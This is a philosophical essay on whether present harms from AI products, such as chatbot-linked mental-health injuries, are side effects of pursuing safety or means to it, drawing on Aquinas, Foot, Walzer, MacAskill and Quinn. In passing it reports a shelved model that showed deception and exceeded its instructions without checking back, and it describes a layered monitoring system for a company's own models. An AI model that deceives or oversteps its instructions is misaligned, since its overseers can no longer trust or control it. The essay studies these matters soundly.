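# Present AI harms and the doctrine of double effect: side effects of pursuing safety, or means to it?

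## What double effect and the means principle say

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy that says a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine, and philosophers, military officers and judges have since applied it to war and medicine. AI companies whose products do harm now could argue that the harm comes with work that will prevent something worse, and the doctrine bears on that defence.

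Suppose a company sells a chatbot that most customers find useful, but long conversations with it make some users' mental illness worse. The company knows this will happen to some users, but not which ones. It spends part of its income from the chatbot on research into preventing catastrophes from more powerful systems. The first half of this case resembles what plaintiffs now allege in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that eight US state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. In the same week, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, over the death of a 15-year-old and alleged damage to users' mental health. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.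 The second half of the case is an assumption that the research is real and that the chatbot pays for it.

Present AI harms are harms that AI development or use is already causing, and the safety goal is to prevent serious or catastrophic harm from AI. The question is whether the users' injuries are a side effect of pursuing the safety goal or part of the means to it, and whether the answer matters. Little has been published on this question as it applies to AI. The arguments come from writing on self-defence, bombing and runaway trolleys, and applying them to a software company takes a further step.

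### From self-defence to four conditions

Accounts of double effect usually start with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and his discussion of killing an attacker. Augustine had written that a private person may not kill in order to avoid death. In the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas argued that self-defence can be lawful because one act can have two effects, and its moral character depends on the effect that the agent intends. A defender's blow may both save the defender's life and kill the attacker, and the act is lawful if the defender intends only to save their own life. A defender who uses more violence than the defence needs acts unlawfully, even if their intention is good. Only people with public authority, such as soldiers in battle, may intend the killing itself, and they must do it for the common good.

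Scholars disagree over whether this is already the modern doctrine. Vicente Alonso argued in a 1937 dissertation that for Aquinas a person "intends" only the ultimate end of an act. On that reading, a defender may choose the attacker's death as a means, provided he does not want it for its own sake. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), replied that Aquinas elsewhere treats intermediate ends as intended too, and that this same article mentions officers who intend a killing for the common good, and so intend it as a means. Mangan's argument is more convincing, though he conceded that the text is not entirely clear. The dispute matters here because hardly any company wants its customers to suffer as an end in itself, so if "intend" covered only ultimate ends, almost every company would easily pass the test of intention.

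Mangan's article also contains a formulation that later writers still quote. A person may perform an act that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

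One of Mangan's examples, from the First Book of Maccabees, illustrates the third condition. Eleazar, fighting a hostile king, got under the elephant he thought was carrying the king and stabbed it, foreseeing that it would fall and kill him. His death did not help bring the king down, since the plan would have worked just as well if he had rolled clear in time. The fourth condition, proportionality, requires the good that the agent seeks to be great enough to justify the side effect, and how much good is enough is a hard question. Mangan offered the principle as a guide to prudent judgement rather than a formula, and admitted that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions.

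Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thought the traditional conditions excused people too easily. His example comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, an ordinary soldier in the First World War who was clearing cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. Civilians were hiding in some of them, so Richards and another man shouted down first, although any German soldiers below might then have come out firing. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer.

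Walzer argues that the old conditions would have allowed Richards to throw without shouting. Clearing cellars was a legitimate act of war, the family's death would have served no purpose of his, and the balance of good and harm over many cellars would probably have been acceptable. Yet Walzer thinks anyone should expect a soldier to shout, and he doesn't consider it heroism. He therefore added to the condition on intention a requirement that an agent who foresees a harm must also try to reduce it, "accepting costs to himself". This is the minimisation condition, which also requires the agent to prefer less harmful alternatives.

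The requirement that attackers accept risk to spare civilians is separate from proportionality. A raid may kill few enough civilians, given the value of the target, and still be wrong because a warning would have saved them. Attackers may also take every possible care and still kill too many. Walzer limits the risk they must accept to roughly the point where any more would doom the operation or make its losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew low, which made the bombing more accurate but put them in more danger, but nobody required them to attack on foot with explosives.

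Walzer also gives a peacetime example, which is closer to the chatbot case. When a gas company works on the pipes under a street, the residents have a right to strict safety standards, but the company may relax them if an explosion threatens the next street. An AI company that releases a product early because its safety goal is urgent makes the same kind of claim, and it owes some evidence that the danger is urgent.

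Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, explains why the extra demand matters. Without it, soldiers could escape blame by concentrating on the military target and then doing exactly what they were about to do anyway. Luban also points out that how we judge precautions depends on what we take a soldier's ordinary duty to be. If it is to protect his own side, taking a precaution seems generous, but if it is to spare civilians, omitting one seems to shift his risk onto them. People's choice of words tends to assume one of these duties before anyone has argued for it. Similarly, an AI company can describe three months of extra testing as a sacrifice, while its users can describe a launch without the testing as a transfer of risk to them. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, whom Luban opposes, rejected part of Walzer's demand outright, holding that a state may rank its own soldiers' lives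 above those of enemy civilians outside its control.

### Means and side effects

In traditional Catholic use, the doctrine works alongside an absolute ban on killing an innocent person as a means, however good the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also describes a secular version without the ban, on which a reason strong enough to justify a harm as a side effect may be too weak to justify the same harm as a means. Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, also describes harms as harder to justify as means than as side effects. If a death turns out to be a means to the safety goal, the absolute version rules it out, while the secular version requires a stronger justification, which a large enough benefit might still provide. The absolute ban concerns only very grave acts such as killing, so the secular version is the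 relevant one for most present AI harms, such as a lost job or an exposed medical record.

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. The terror bomber attacks the civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Both are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians, yet people widely judge that the terror bomber acts impermissibly and the tactical bomber does not. Only the terror bomber's plan depends on harming civilians. If every civilian had left town the night before, the tactical bomber's mission would still succeed and the terror bomber's would fail.

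Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, draws the same contrast using a tram driver and a judge. The driver's runaway tram is heading for five men working on the track, and he can only steer it onto another track, where there is one man. The judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. Foot observes that if the man on the track survives by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver does not get down and kill him, whereas if the innocent man proves hard to hang, the judge has to kill him some other way.

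Later philosophers turned Foot's tram into the trolley problem. In one case, a bystander throws a switch and diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In the other, the bystander pushes somebody onto the track so that the body stops the trolley. One person dies and five live in both cases, but many people accept the switch and reject the push. Double effect offers an explanation, since the death on the side track does nothing to save the five, whereas the plan to push requires the collision. But Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander, later decided that throwing the switch is wrong too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts, she thought that people who would not turn the trolley onto themselves should not turn it onto a stranger. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, and that the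 reasons for limiting the damage remain.

In double effect, a side effect is a result that the agent foresees but that does not help bring about the agent's end. A harm is a means if it does help bring about that end. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) notes that AI researchers commonly use "side effects" for indirect results of a system's deployment that nobody anticipated, whereas double effect concerns only harms that someone foresaw.

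### Using people

Under the means principle, it is especially hard to justify harming people by using them, or what is theirs, for an end they have not accepted. *The Scope of the Means Principle* examines the philosopher Jonathan Quong's version, on which it is wrong to harm someone in pursuit of an objective if this involves using their body, or other things to which they have a rightful prior claim, unless they have consented to the harm or have a duty to bear it. Quong's test is whether the act could succeed if that person and their property were absent. Switching the trolley to the side track would still save the five if the man there were absent, but the bystander who pushes someone into the trolley's path needs that person's body to stop it.

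The two principles often agree, and part company where the people are useful and the harm to them is not. Suppose a company trains a filter for abusive messages on private conversations whose authors never agreed to it. Their loss of privacy does nothing for the filter, which would work equally well if none of them minded, so double effect on a strict reading classes the loss as a side effect. But the filter needs the conversations. This is harmful use: involving people in a plan for the sake of that involvement, where the involvement harms them even though the harm itself is of no use. (Warren Quinn rebuilt double effect itself along these lines.)

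Defenders of the means principle disagree about whether using someone depends on the agent's intentions. Victor Tadros thinks it does. According to Alec Walen's *Wrongdoing Without Motives* (2013), Tadros holds that to use a person is to form a plan in which that person serves as a tool. Quong considers only the part the person plays in the act's success. Quong's version is much easier to apply to a company of several thousand people, whose executives, engineers and sales staff may have quite different intentions. Tadros thinks a harm counts for more when the victim is used, but he does not treat the principle as absolute and would allow killing one person as a means of saving a million.

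### Foreseen harms, and harms that people merely allow

Showing that a harm is a side effect is not enough to justify it. Foot compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous with imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil to get more business. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die. The merchants could truthfully say that the deaths were not part of their plan, but they are still murderers, because earning a living could not justify the deaths, whether intended or only foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar medical example, in which a doctor may not justify treating kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that the death was only foreseen. An AI company therefore needs more of a defense than that it foresaw a harm but did not intend it. In the chatbot case, the justification has to come from the safety goal and from what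 the company did to limit the harm, not from the profit.

It is also not always wrong to intend a harm as a means. Surgeons who amputate a limb to save a patient's life regret the damage, but they cause it intentionally, for the patient's own good.

This distinction is also different from the one between causing harm and allowing it, though people confuse the two. Harm can be caused or allowed either as a means or as a side effect. The person who switches the trolley causes a death as a side effect. Doctors who divide a scarce drug among five patients, when the whole supply would have saved a sixth, allow a death as a side effect. *The Scope of the Means Principle* gives a case of allowing harm as a means. Billy is sliding on ice into the path of a trolley, and Sarah, who could easily catch him, holds back so that his body will slow the trolley and save five others. Although she never touches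 him, she uses him nearly as much as if she had pushed him.

Foot thought the distinction between causing harm and allowing it explained most of what people used double effect to explain. The duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help. Her driver must injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to help others. Thomson's bystander case is a problem for this account, because a bystander who does nothing injures nobody, yet most people think it permissible to throw the switch. The difference between injuring and failing to help still matters despite that objection, even if it does not explain every trolley case.

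It matters here because critics of AI safety work often complain of neglect. *AI Safety* (2024) warns that a shallow notion of safety would let structural harms continue, such as racist predictive policing and the poor wages that gig-work algorithms set. A researcher who studies future catastrophes and leaves policing software to others has not caused the harm that software does. Like the doctors' choice about the drug, the researcher's choice concerns who gets help first, and double effect has little bearing on it. The company in the chatbot case is in a different position because its own product causes the injury.

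Part of the complaint goes further than neglect, because *AI Safety* also suggests that the label "safe AI" could give large companies cover to carry on as before. Foot distinguishes allowing something by not stepping in from allowing it by removing an obstacle that was holding it back. If talk of safety did weaken resistance to harmful products, the people talking about safety would have removed an obstacle, which is much closer to taking part than failing to step in.

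### How present harms connect with the safety goal

When someone causes a present AI harm and gives the safety goal as the reason, the harm can relate to that goal in at least five ways.

In the chatbot case, customers pay, some of them come to harm, and the money funds research. The payment serves the safety goal, so it matters whether the harm plays any part in producing the payment.

Data and labour make a more direct connection. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* points to hidden harms to people in building AI systems, including harms to privacy, and describes them as a by-product of the resources that a model requires. "By-product" describes the cause fairly but does not settle the moral question, because those resources include people's records and working hours, and a safeguard that a company trains on them could not exist without those people.

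A company may also release a product partly to learn from it. If the company learns what it needs from ordinary use, any injuries add nothing to what it learns. But if engineers discover a fault only because it has hurt someone, the injury is, or very nearly is, what the company learns from.

Harm can also serve the safety goal through politics, as when a scandal leads legislators to pass a law they would not otherwise have passed. Whether anyone counted on the scandal is a separate question.

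Lastly, safeguards can themselves cause harm. A chatbot that refuses all talk of suicide will turn away some people who were looking for help, and an age check may require adults to hand over identity documents. These cases are most like the tactical bomber's. The refusal rule does not depend on anyone going without help, and its designers would welcome a version that turned nobody away. The minimisation condition also requires them to look for such a version and to accept some burden in doing so.

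## The case that the harms are side effects: revenue that pays for safety research

A company that sells a harmful chatbot and spends part of the income on safety research resembles a person who takes a well-paid job in a harmful industry and gives much of the salary to charity. The philosopher MacAskill (2013) argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that such a person often does better than someone who earns less in harmless work. He was writing about graduates choosing careers and did not make the comparison with an AI company.

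MacAskill defends only careers he calls morally controversial, such as work in petrochemicals, arms and some kinds of finance, and not contract killing or child trafficking. He has to answer the objection that a donor in a harmful job is like the surgeon in the Transplant case, who kills one healthy person and uses the organs to save five others. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon acts wrongly. MacAskill describes two conditions under which the donor's choice is different.

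### The engineer and her replacement

MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, who can work as an engineer for a petrochemical company whose carbon dioxide emissions harm everyone in the world a little. The job pays better than anything else open to her, and she would give much of the salary away. If she turns it down, another engineer will take it and probably keep the money, and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide. According to the replaceability argument, Sophie's impact is only the difference between what she does in the job and what her replacement would have done. Her emissions would be no worse than the replacement's, and perhaps lower because she cares about the climate, while her donations would be extra. MacAskill concludes that her taking the job leaves nobody worse off and some people better off. He argues that all of the world's worst-off people would ask her to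 take it if they understood the situation.

He compares her to Jim, a character in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save nineteen people by killing a twentieth, who would die anyway. Williams invented Jim to attack utilitarianism, yet even he supposed that Jim should probably kill him.

Jim's case shows that replaceability is a separate argument from double effect. The nineteen go free because Jim kills the twentieth, so the death is a means, and Jim's excuse is that the man would have died anyway. An AI company that says its rivals would sell the same product makes the same kind of excuse. If the excuse is good, it covers harms whether they are means or side effects. The company can still argue that the harm is a side effect even if the excuse fails.

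The excuse is probably weaker for a company than for Sophie. She is competing for a job that exists whether or not she applies, but a company that enters a market may enlarge it, give its rivals a reason to hurry and convince investors that the product sells. Critics make roughly this complaint about the safety-minded researchers who built some of the early large language models. Other people might have built such models eventually, but the critics think these researchers made them arrive years earlier.

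Staff at the companies do describe strong competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covers a petition whose signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted that no lab could realistically slow down alone. That supports the claim that one company's restraint would achieve little. But Axios also calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's choice adds to the pressure on the others. Each company can truthfully say that the others would carry on, but all four are still to blame for the injuries their products cause.

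### The speculator and Schindler

The replaceability argument does not cover every harmful job, because a replacement might harm different people. MacAskill's example is a trader who speculates on wheat, which makes the price less stable and hurts the global poor. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it and make different trades that harm other people. Some of the people she harms would therefore have been unharmed if she had turned it down, so she cannot tell them that it would have happened anyway.

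MacAskill then applies double effect to the trader, who foresees the harm but does not intend it. She intends to make money and use it to help the poor, and if she could make as much without harming anyone, she would. Whether she should take the job then depends partly on how much harm she would do compared with the person who would otherwise take it. If she avoids the most damaging trades and does less harm overall, she is like the bystander who diverts the trolley, and she has a reason to take the job even if it pays no more than a harmless one. If she does as much harm as her replacement, or more, she is like the tactical bomber, and only a much larger good could justify taking the job. MacAskill doubts that it would be right to kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others.

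MacAskill gives Oskar Schindler as a real example. Schindler ran factories for the Nazis that produced mess kits and later ammunition. He used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill thinks we would admire this choice even if Schindler could have escaped and saved far fewer people. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to harmful careers because of the harm has to explain why Schindler acted well.

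An AI company is like Schindler only to a limited extent. Schindler spent his proceeds well, but he also reduced the harm at its source, whereas an AI company usually tries to make its product as good and as widely used as possible. It would be more like Schindler if it held back a product that would have made money. Schindler was also saving his own workers and could see whether they lived, while a company that pays for research into future catastrophes cannot check its results so easily.

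### Would she take the same money from harmless work?

MacAskill's remark about the trader can serve as a general test. If the agent would take the same money for harmless work, the harm was not what she wanted.

Almost everyone passes this equal-money test. A contract killer may have nothing against his victims and would accept the same fee for harmless work. The surgeon in Transplant would much rather use organs grown in a laboratory. Yet both need someone to die for their actual plans to work. Passing the test shows only that a person does not want the harm for its own sake, and if Mangan was right about Aquinas, people also intend the means they choose. So the test cannot distinguish the trader from the surgeon, which is what MacAskill needs it to do.

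Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Someone who turns down harmless work at the same pay to stay in the harmful job can no longer say that she accepts the harm for the sake of her donations.

The removal test does better at finding means. Under this test, a harm is a means if the plan would fail without it, with everything else unchanged. The killer earns nothing if his target survives, and the five patients die if the healthy one keeps his organs. But if the atmosphere somehow absorbed Sophie's carbon dioxide without warming, her employer would sell just as much oil and pay her just as well. The trader's plan would also work without the harm, at least on simple assumptions. If a relief agency protected poor families from every change in the price of wheat, and the market moved as before, her contracts would pay the same.

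In *Doing Harm Through Law?*, MacAskill makes the same argument about a corporate lawyer whose work for drug companies helps to suppress cheap generic medicines, again calling the harm to the poor an unintended side effect. That seems right for patients who can afford neither the generic nor the original, because they were never going to buy the original and a charity could give it to them without costing the client a sale. But some patients could have bought the generic and now have to pay more for the original, so the client earns income from their loss. An AI product can also earn money from a harm, for instance if it profits from compulsive use, and the side-effect position is much less secure there.

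The removal test helps show whether a harm is a means, and the equal-money test helps show whether the agent would give up the harm if a good alternative were available. A company that wants to use MacAskill's defence should be able to pass both tests.

### Harms outside the sale

The side-effect position is easiest to defend when the person who suffers is not the customer. Suppose a fraudster pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it to write convincing messages to pensioners. If every message landed unread in a spam folder, the pensioners would keep their savings and the company would lose, at most, one subscription. Its other customers pay for help with essays, spreadsheets and code. The company would also gladly take $20 from an honest customer instead. The position would be harder to defend if a large share of the customers were fraudsters who stayed because the fraud worked, since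 much of the income would then come from the victims.

Harm to outsiders can also occur before a company sells anything. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI dealt with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it a hack and describes new protocols meant to keep models under OpenAI's control during training. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. The incident lost OpenAI money and brought in none, so any damage it did to others was a side effect at most. If nobody at OpenAI foresaw the damage, it was an accident, and the relevant question is whether the company was careless.

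Pollution from data centres has the same structure, although it is easier to foresee. Suppose a data centre runs on gas turbines and the exhaust makes people nearby ill. The illness is a side effect, because the servers would run just as well and the company would earn just as much if the wind carried the exhaust out to sea.

Now suppose that filters would prevent most of the illness for $3 million a year. Buying them would reduce the company's income, but only because filters cost money, not because the illness helps the company earn it. In the removal test, we imagine the harm disappearing at no cost to find out whether anyone's illness helps the plan along. The minimisation condition covers how much the company should pay to prevent the illness, so a company can pass the removal test and still behave badly by not buying the filters.

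The company might reply that it would rather spend the $3 million on safety research. It would then be funding part of that research with money saved by using power that harms its neighbours' health, although it has other income it could use. Walzer requires the agent to accept costs to himself, and a company does not meet that requirement by choosing the cheapest power and giving the savings to a good cause.

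### Harms that safeguards do

When a safeguard causes the harm, the link between the harm and the safety goal does not involve revenue. Suppose a company checks a million conversations for signs that someone is planning serious violence, and 100 of the conversations contain such a plan. Its filter catches 95 of those but also wrongly flags one per cent of the harmless conversations, or 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged conversations involves a real plan. The people wrongly flagged may lose their accounts or find that a stranger has read their messages.

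Those 9,999 people contribute nothing to the 95 catches. If the filter had left them alone, the company would have found the same 95 dangerous users with far less work. The harm is unavoidable for now, because the company could not catch so many with this filter without some false alarms. But an unavoidable result can still be a side effect, like the deaths near the tactical bomber's target.

The minimisation condition may call for a second check. If reviewers cleared nine out of ten of the harmless conversations before anyone lost an account, about 1,000 people would suffer instead of 9,999. The reviewers would cost money and have to read private messages, so the check would also do some harm.

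OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the multi-stage system the company has built to monitor its own models. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule will presumably stop some harmless research. OpenAI also kept a significant number of research tasks on hold until they met its new security standards, and it moved safety and alignment work to the front of the queue, which implies that some of that work was waiting too. The delays do nothing to make the models safer, and OpenAI would have preferred isolated systems that were ready at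 once.

Safeguards that block speech are harder to classify. A chatbot may refuse to explain how a virus spreads because it cannot distinguish a virologist from a terrorist. The virologist's wasted afternoon is a side effect, since the refusal would protect the public just as well if she found the answer in a textbook. But suppose the company refuses because she would publish the answer where terrorists could read it. Then the safeguard works by keeping the answer from her. Her lost afternoon still isn't useful to anyone, but it is much more closely tied to withholding the answer, which is useful.

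### What the companies say about money

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, openly connects its income to safety. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success and that success as central to its mission, partly because it allows the company to do research on frontier models, the most advanced ones. Lawfare reports that the company denies using its stated values to disguise purely commercial motives.

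The same document contains a version of the replaceability argument. Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument does not depend on revenue funding extra safety research, because Anthropic's presence alone might do good if it kept a less careful company out of first place. The constitution does not settle the empirical question of whether Anthropic keeps any company out or adds one more to the race.

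OpenAI, by contrast, says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it treats safety as a science and learns from "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems in stages. On this account, customers help safety by using the product rather than by paying for it. An injury to a user might then be part of what the company learns from, so passing the removal test on income would not be enough to show that the harm is a side effect.

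People who work on safety inside these companies often defend working there with little mention of revenue. Some of them think AI could well destroy humanity, and that in a better coordinated world no company would be allowed to build far more powerful systems. But they argue that a frontier company can do things outsiders cannot, such as studying the most capable models directly, publishing evidence of danger and setting an example for the industry. They may add that one person's work can do good even at a company that does harm overall.

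Double effect fits this defence fairly well. A safety researcher may foresee that her work will make the company more attractive to customers and so speed up the race between companies. The extra speed is a side effect, because her research would be just as useful without it and she would be delighted if it didn't happen. But if she owns shares in the company, she has a financial reason to underestimate the side effect. MacAskill recognised a similar danger for the donors he discussed, who might lose their ideals among rich colleagues and keep their earnings. He suggested that they publicly declare their intention to give or legally bind themselves to do so.

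### How much of the income reaches safety

The main objection to the side-effect position is that the income is not meant for safety. A company may say that its chatbot pays for safety research while most of the money goes into larger models, sales staff, data centres and returns for investors. Anthropic's phrase "research on frontier models" is open to this objection because it can mean making the models more capable as well as making them safer.

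The available figures do not settle the matter. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the inference it monitors, meaning running models rather than training them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of the total, the extra computing would equal two per cent of the total, and if it monitored half, ten per cent. A spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

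Money that a company spends on controlling the dangers of its own products belongs mostly under the minimisation condition. Monitoring, for example, protects people from OpenAI's own models, so most of the need for it would disappear if OpenAI stopped building them. A factory ought to fit filters to its chimneys, but it cannot cite the filters as the good that justifies the smoke. To justify harm to users as a side effect of pursuing safety, the company needs to show that it makes people safer than they would have been without the company, for instance by producing research that other developers can use.

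The companies' choices may be better evidence than their budgets. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models improve by earning rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune reported that work on products for customers continued.

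Anthropic did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Both companies were slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. A critic could take this as evidence that companies put safety first only when they can afford to. Anthropic could answer that a company with adequate safeguards has no reason to pause. Judging between these views would require knowing how good the safeguards were.

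The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Astra was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI had described it as state of the art in software engineering, science and several other areas. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

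OpenAI probably lost some income by shelving a model shortly before its planned release, which counts against the view that safety is only a slogan. But it also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because customers do not want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A clearer test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people. The August pause is closer to that test, because customers would not have noticed weak security in a research cluster until something went wrong.

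### Mixed aims

Critics can combine these points into a serious case. Companies founded on concern about safety now compete to sell products, the people who profit from the sales decide how much safety is enough, and outsiders cannot see how much money reaches safety research. Even the companies' restraint has often coincided with their interests. If the companies' real purpose is to grow, the critics say, it is misleading to call users' injuries a side effect of pursuing safety.

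The defender can accept much of this and still deny that the injuries are a means. Even if nine-tenths of the income goes to growth and profit, the worsening of a user's illness after long conversations with the chatbot need not contribute to either the profit or the research. If he had stayed well and kept paying, both would have been at least as large. Similarly, the tactical bomber who wants a medal as well as a shorter war still has no use for the civilians' deaths. Adding a selfish aim to a plan changes what the harm is a side effect of, but the harm becomes a means only if that aim requires it.

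This reply seems correct, but it justifies less than a company might hope. Foot's oil merchants could have said the same, and it would not have excused them. If the income is mainly for growth, then growth has to justify most of the harm, and the company can weigh its safety goal only against the harm from the part of the business that the research needs. A company that could pay for its research with a smaller or more careful product cannot use the research to excuse everything it sells.

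A version of the equal-money test gives some idea of how far safety is the purpose. Suppose a foundation offered to fund all of a company's safety research, at its present level and for as long as the research continued, if the company withdrew its most harmful product. A company that sold the product only to fund the research would accept. Anthropic might refuse without inconsistency because it also wants to stay at the frontier, but its defence would then rest on the claim that a worse company would take its place. A company that refused only because the product made more money than the research cost would show that it also valued the surplus.

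Real companies will rarely receive such an offer. But they could bind themselves, much as MacAskill recommends to donors, to spend a stated share of their income on safety research that outsiders can check. The harm would be a side effect with or without this commitment, but the commitment would give users better evidence that the company would actually do the good that is supposed to justify the harm.

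## The case that the people harmed are being used

Some plans pass the removal test even though they would not work if the people they harm had never been there. Several philosophers think such plans are especially hard to justify.

The philosopher Warren Quinn illustrated the idea with doctors who lack the resources to deal with a new and deadly disease. In one version, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure, and the stubborn cases go without treatment. In the other, they deliberately leave the stubborn cases untreated to study the disease, and they expect what they learn to do as much good in the long run. The blogger marieljohn (2010) notes in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, a summary of Quinn's argument, that the untreated patients know nothing of the decision in either version. Yet the study seems worse. If the stubborn cases had gone to another hospital, the doctors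 who were short of resources would be glad, but the doctors running the study would have lost their experiment.

### Quinn's direct agency

*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) responds partly to Jonathan Bennett's puzzle about the terror bomber. The bomber wants the enemy government to believe that civilians have died. His plan would work just as well if they only looked dead until the surrender and then turned out to be alive. He doesn't need them to actually die, so a strict reading of double effect seems to excuse him.

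Quinn's solution was to look at what the bomber intends for the civilians, whether or not he intends the harm itself. The bomber intends his bombs to hit them, and the bombs kill them. Quinn called this direct agency. Agency is direct if the agent deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved", and the harm to them comes at least partly from that involvement. Agency is indirect if the agent intends no such involvement, or if the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm.

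According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn's definition of direct agency covers harmful use even when the harm is not closely connected with whatever is useful. Quinn did not ban direct agency, but he held that it needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency.

Quinn also distinguished exploiting people from removing them as obstacles. In one of his cases, a woman in labour will die unless a surgeon crushes the head of the fetus. The surgeon deliberately does something to the fetus that kills it, but would have preferred that it not be in the way. The terror bomber, by contrast, needs the civilians for his plan to work. According to marieljohn, Quinn thought this might explain why many people see the operation differently from his other examples. Similarly, rescuers who shoot through hostages to reach a criminal do not intend to harm the hostages in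 the relevant sense, because they would fire in the same way if the hostages were not there. Quinn added that the doctrine should make people stricter about direct agency without making them more relaxed about indirect agency.

Quinn's reason for treating direct agency more severely was broadly Kantian. Both bombers act as if the civilians' lives matter less than the military goal, but the terror bomber also presumes "that the victim is available for one's purposes". Quinn imagined that the civilians had good bomb shelters. The terror bomber could then succeed only if they chose to stay outside, so he would need their help. When there are no shelters, he takes that help by force. The tactical bomber would gain nothing from their staying outside.

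Critics have replied that the tactical bomber also needs the civilians' help, because if the town had anti-aircraft guns, he could succeed only if the civilians decided not to fire them. But staying out of a plan's way is different from contributing to it. The tactical bomber could still destroy the factory if the town were empty, since no one would be there to fire at him, whereas the terror bomber's plan requires civilians to be there.

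### Innocent ways of involving people

Quinn's definition, taken alone, covers far too many cases. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) gives the example of a nephew who asks his wealthy uncle to run out into the rain and close the car windows. Lightning kills the uncle, though the chance of a strike was one in a million. The nephew deliberately involved him in a plan that led to his death. A court that summons a juror also deliberately involves her and restricts her liberty.

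Quinn answered that direct agency makes an act worse only if the act would infringe one of the victim's rights anyway. People generally have no right against being asked to close a car window or summoned to jury service, so direct agency doesn't make these acts worse. Civilians do have a right not to be bombed, so the terror bomber's intention makes an act that was already wrong worse.

McMahan thinks this repair gives up too much. Suppose the nephew expects to inherit a fortune and sends his uncle outside hoping that lightning will kill him. The request infringes the uncle's rights no more than before, yet the nephew's purpose seems to matter greatly. In another of McMahan's cases, a passer-by finds an accident victim who will die within a day unless he gets first aid in the next five minutes. Helping him would expose her to a one-in-ten-thousand risk of a fatal infection, which she is willing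 to take. Then she notices that he carries an organ donor's card. Two of her friends need transplants, so she goes to call an ambulance instead, knowing that he will live just long enough for surgeons to use his organs.

If fear of infection had stopped her, she would have violated none of his rights. Quinn considered such cases and concluded that a bad reason for not helping cannot create a duty to help. McMahan agrees but thinks the point is irrelevant, because it can be wrong to abandon the victim for the sake of his organs even if there was no duty to save him. That seems right, and it means a person can wrongly use someone without infringing any right the victim had beforehand.

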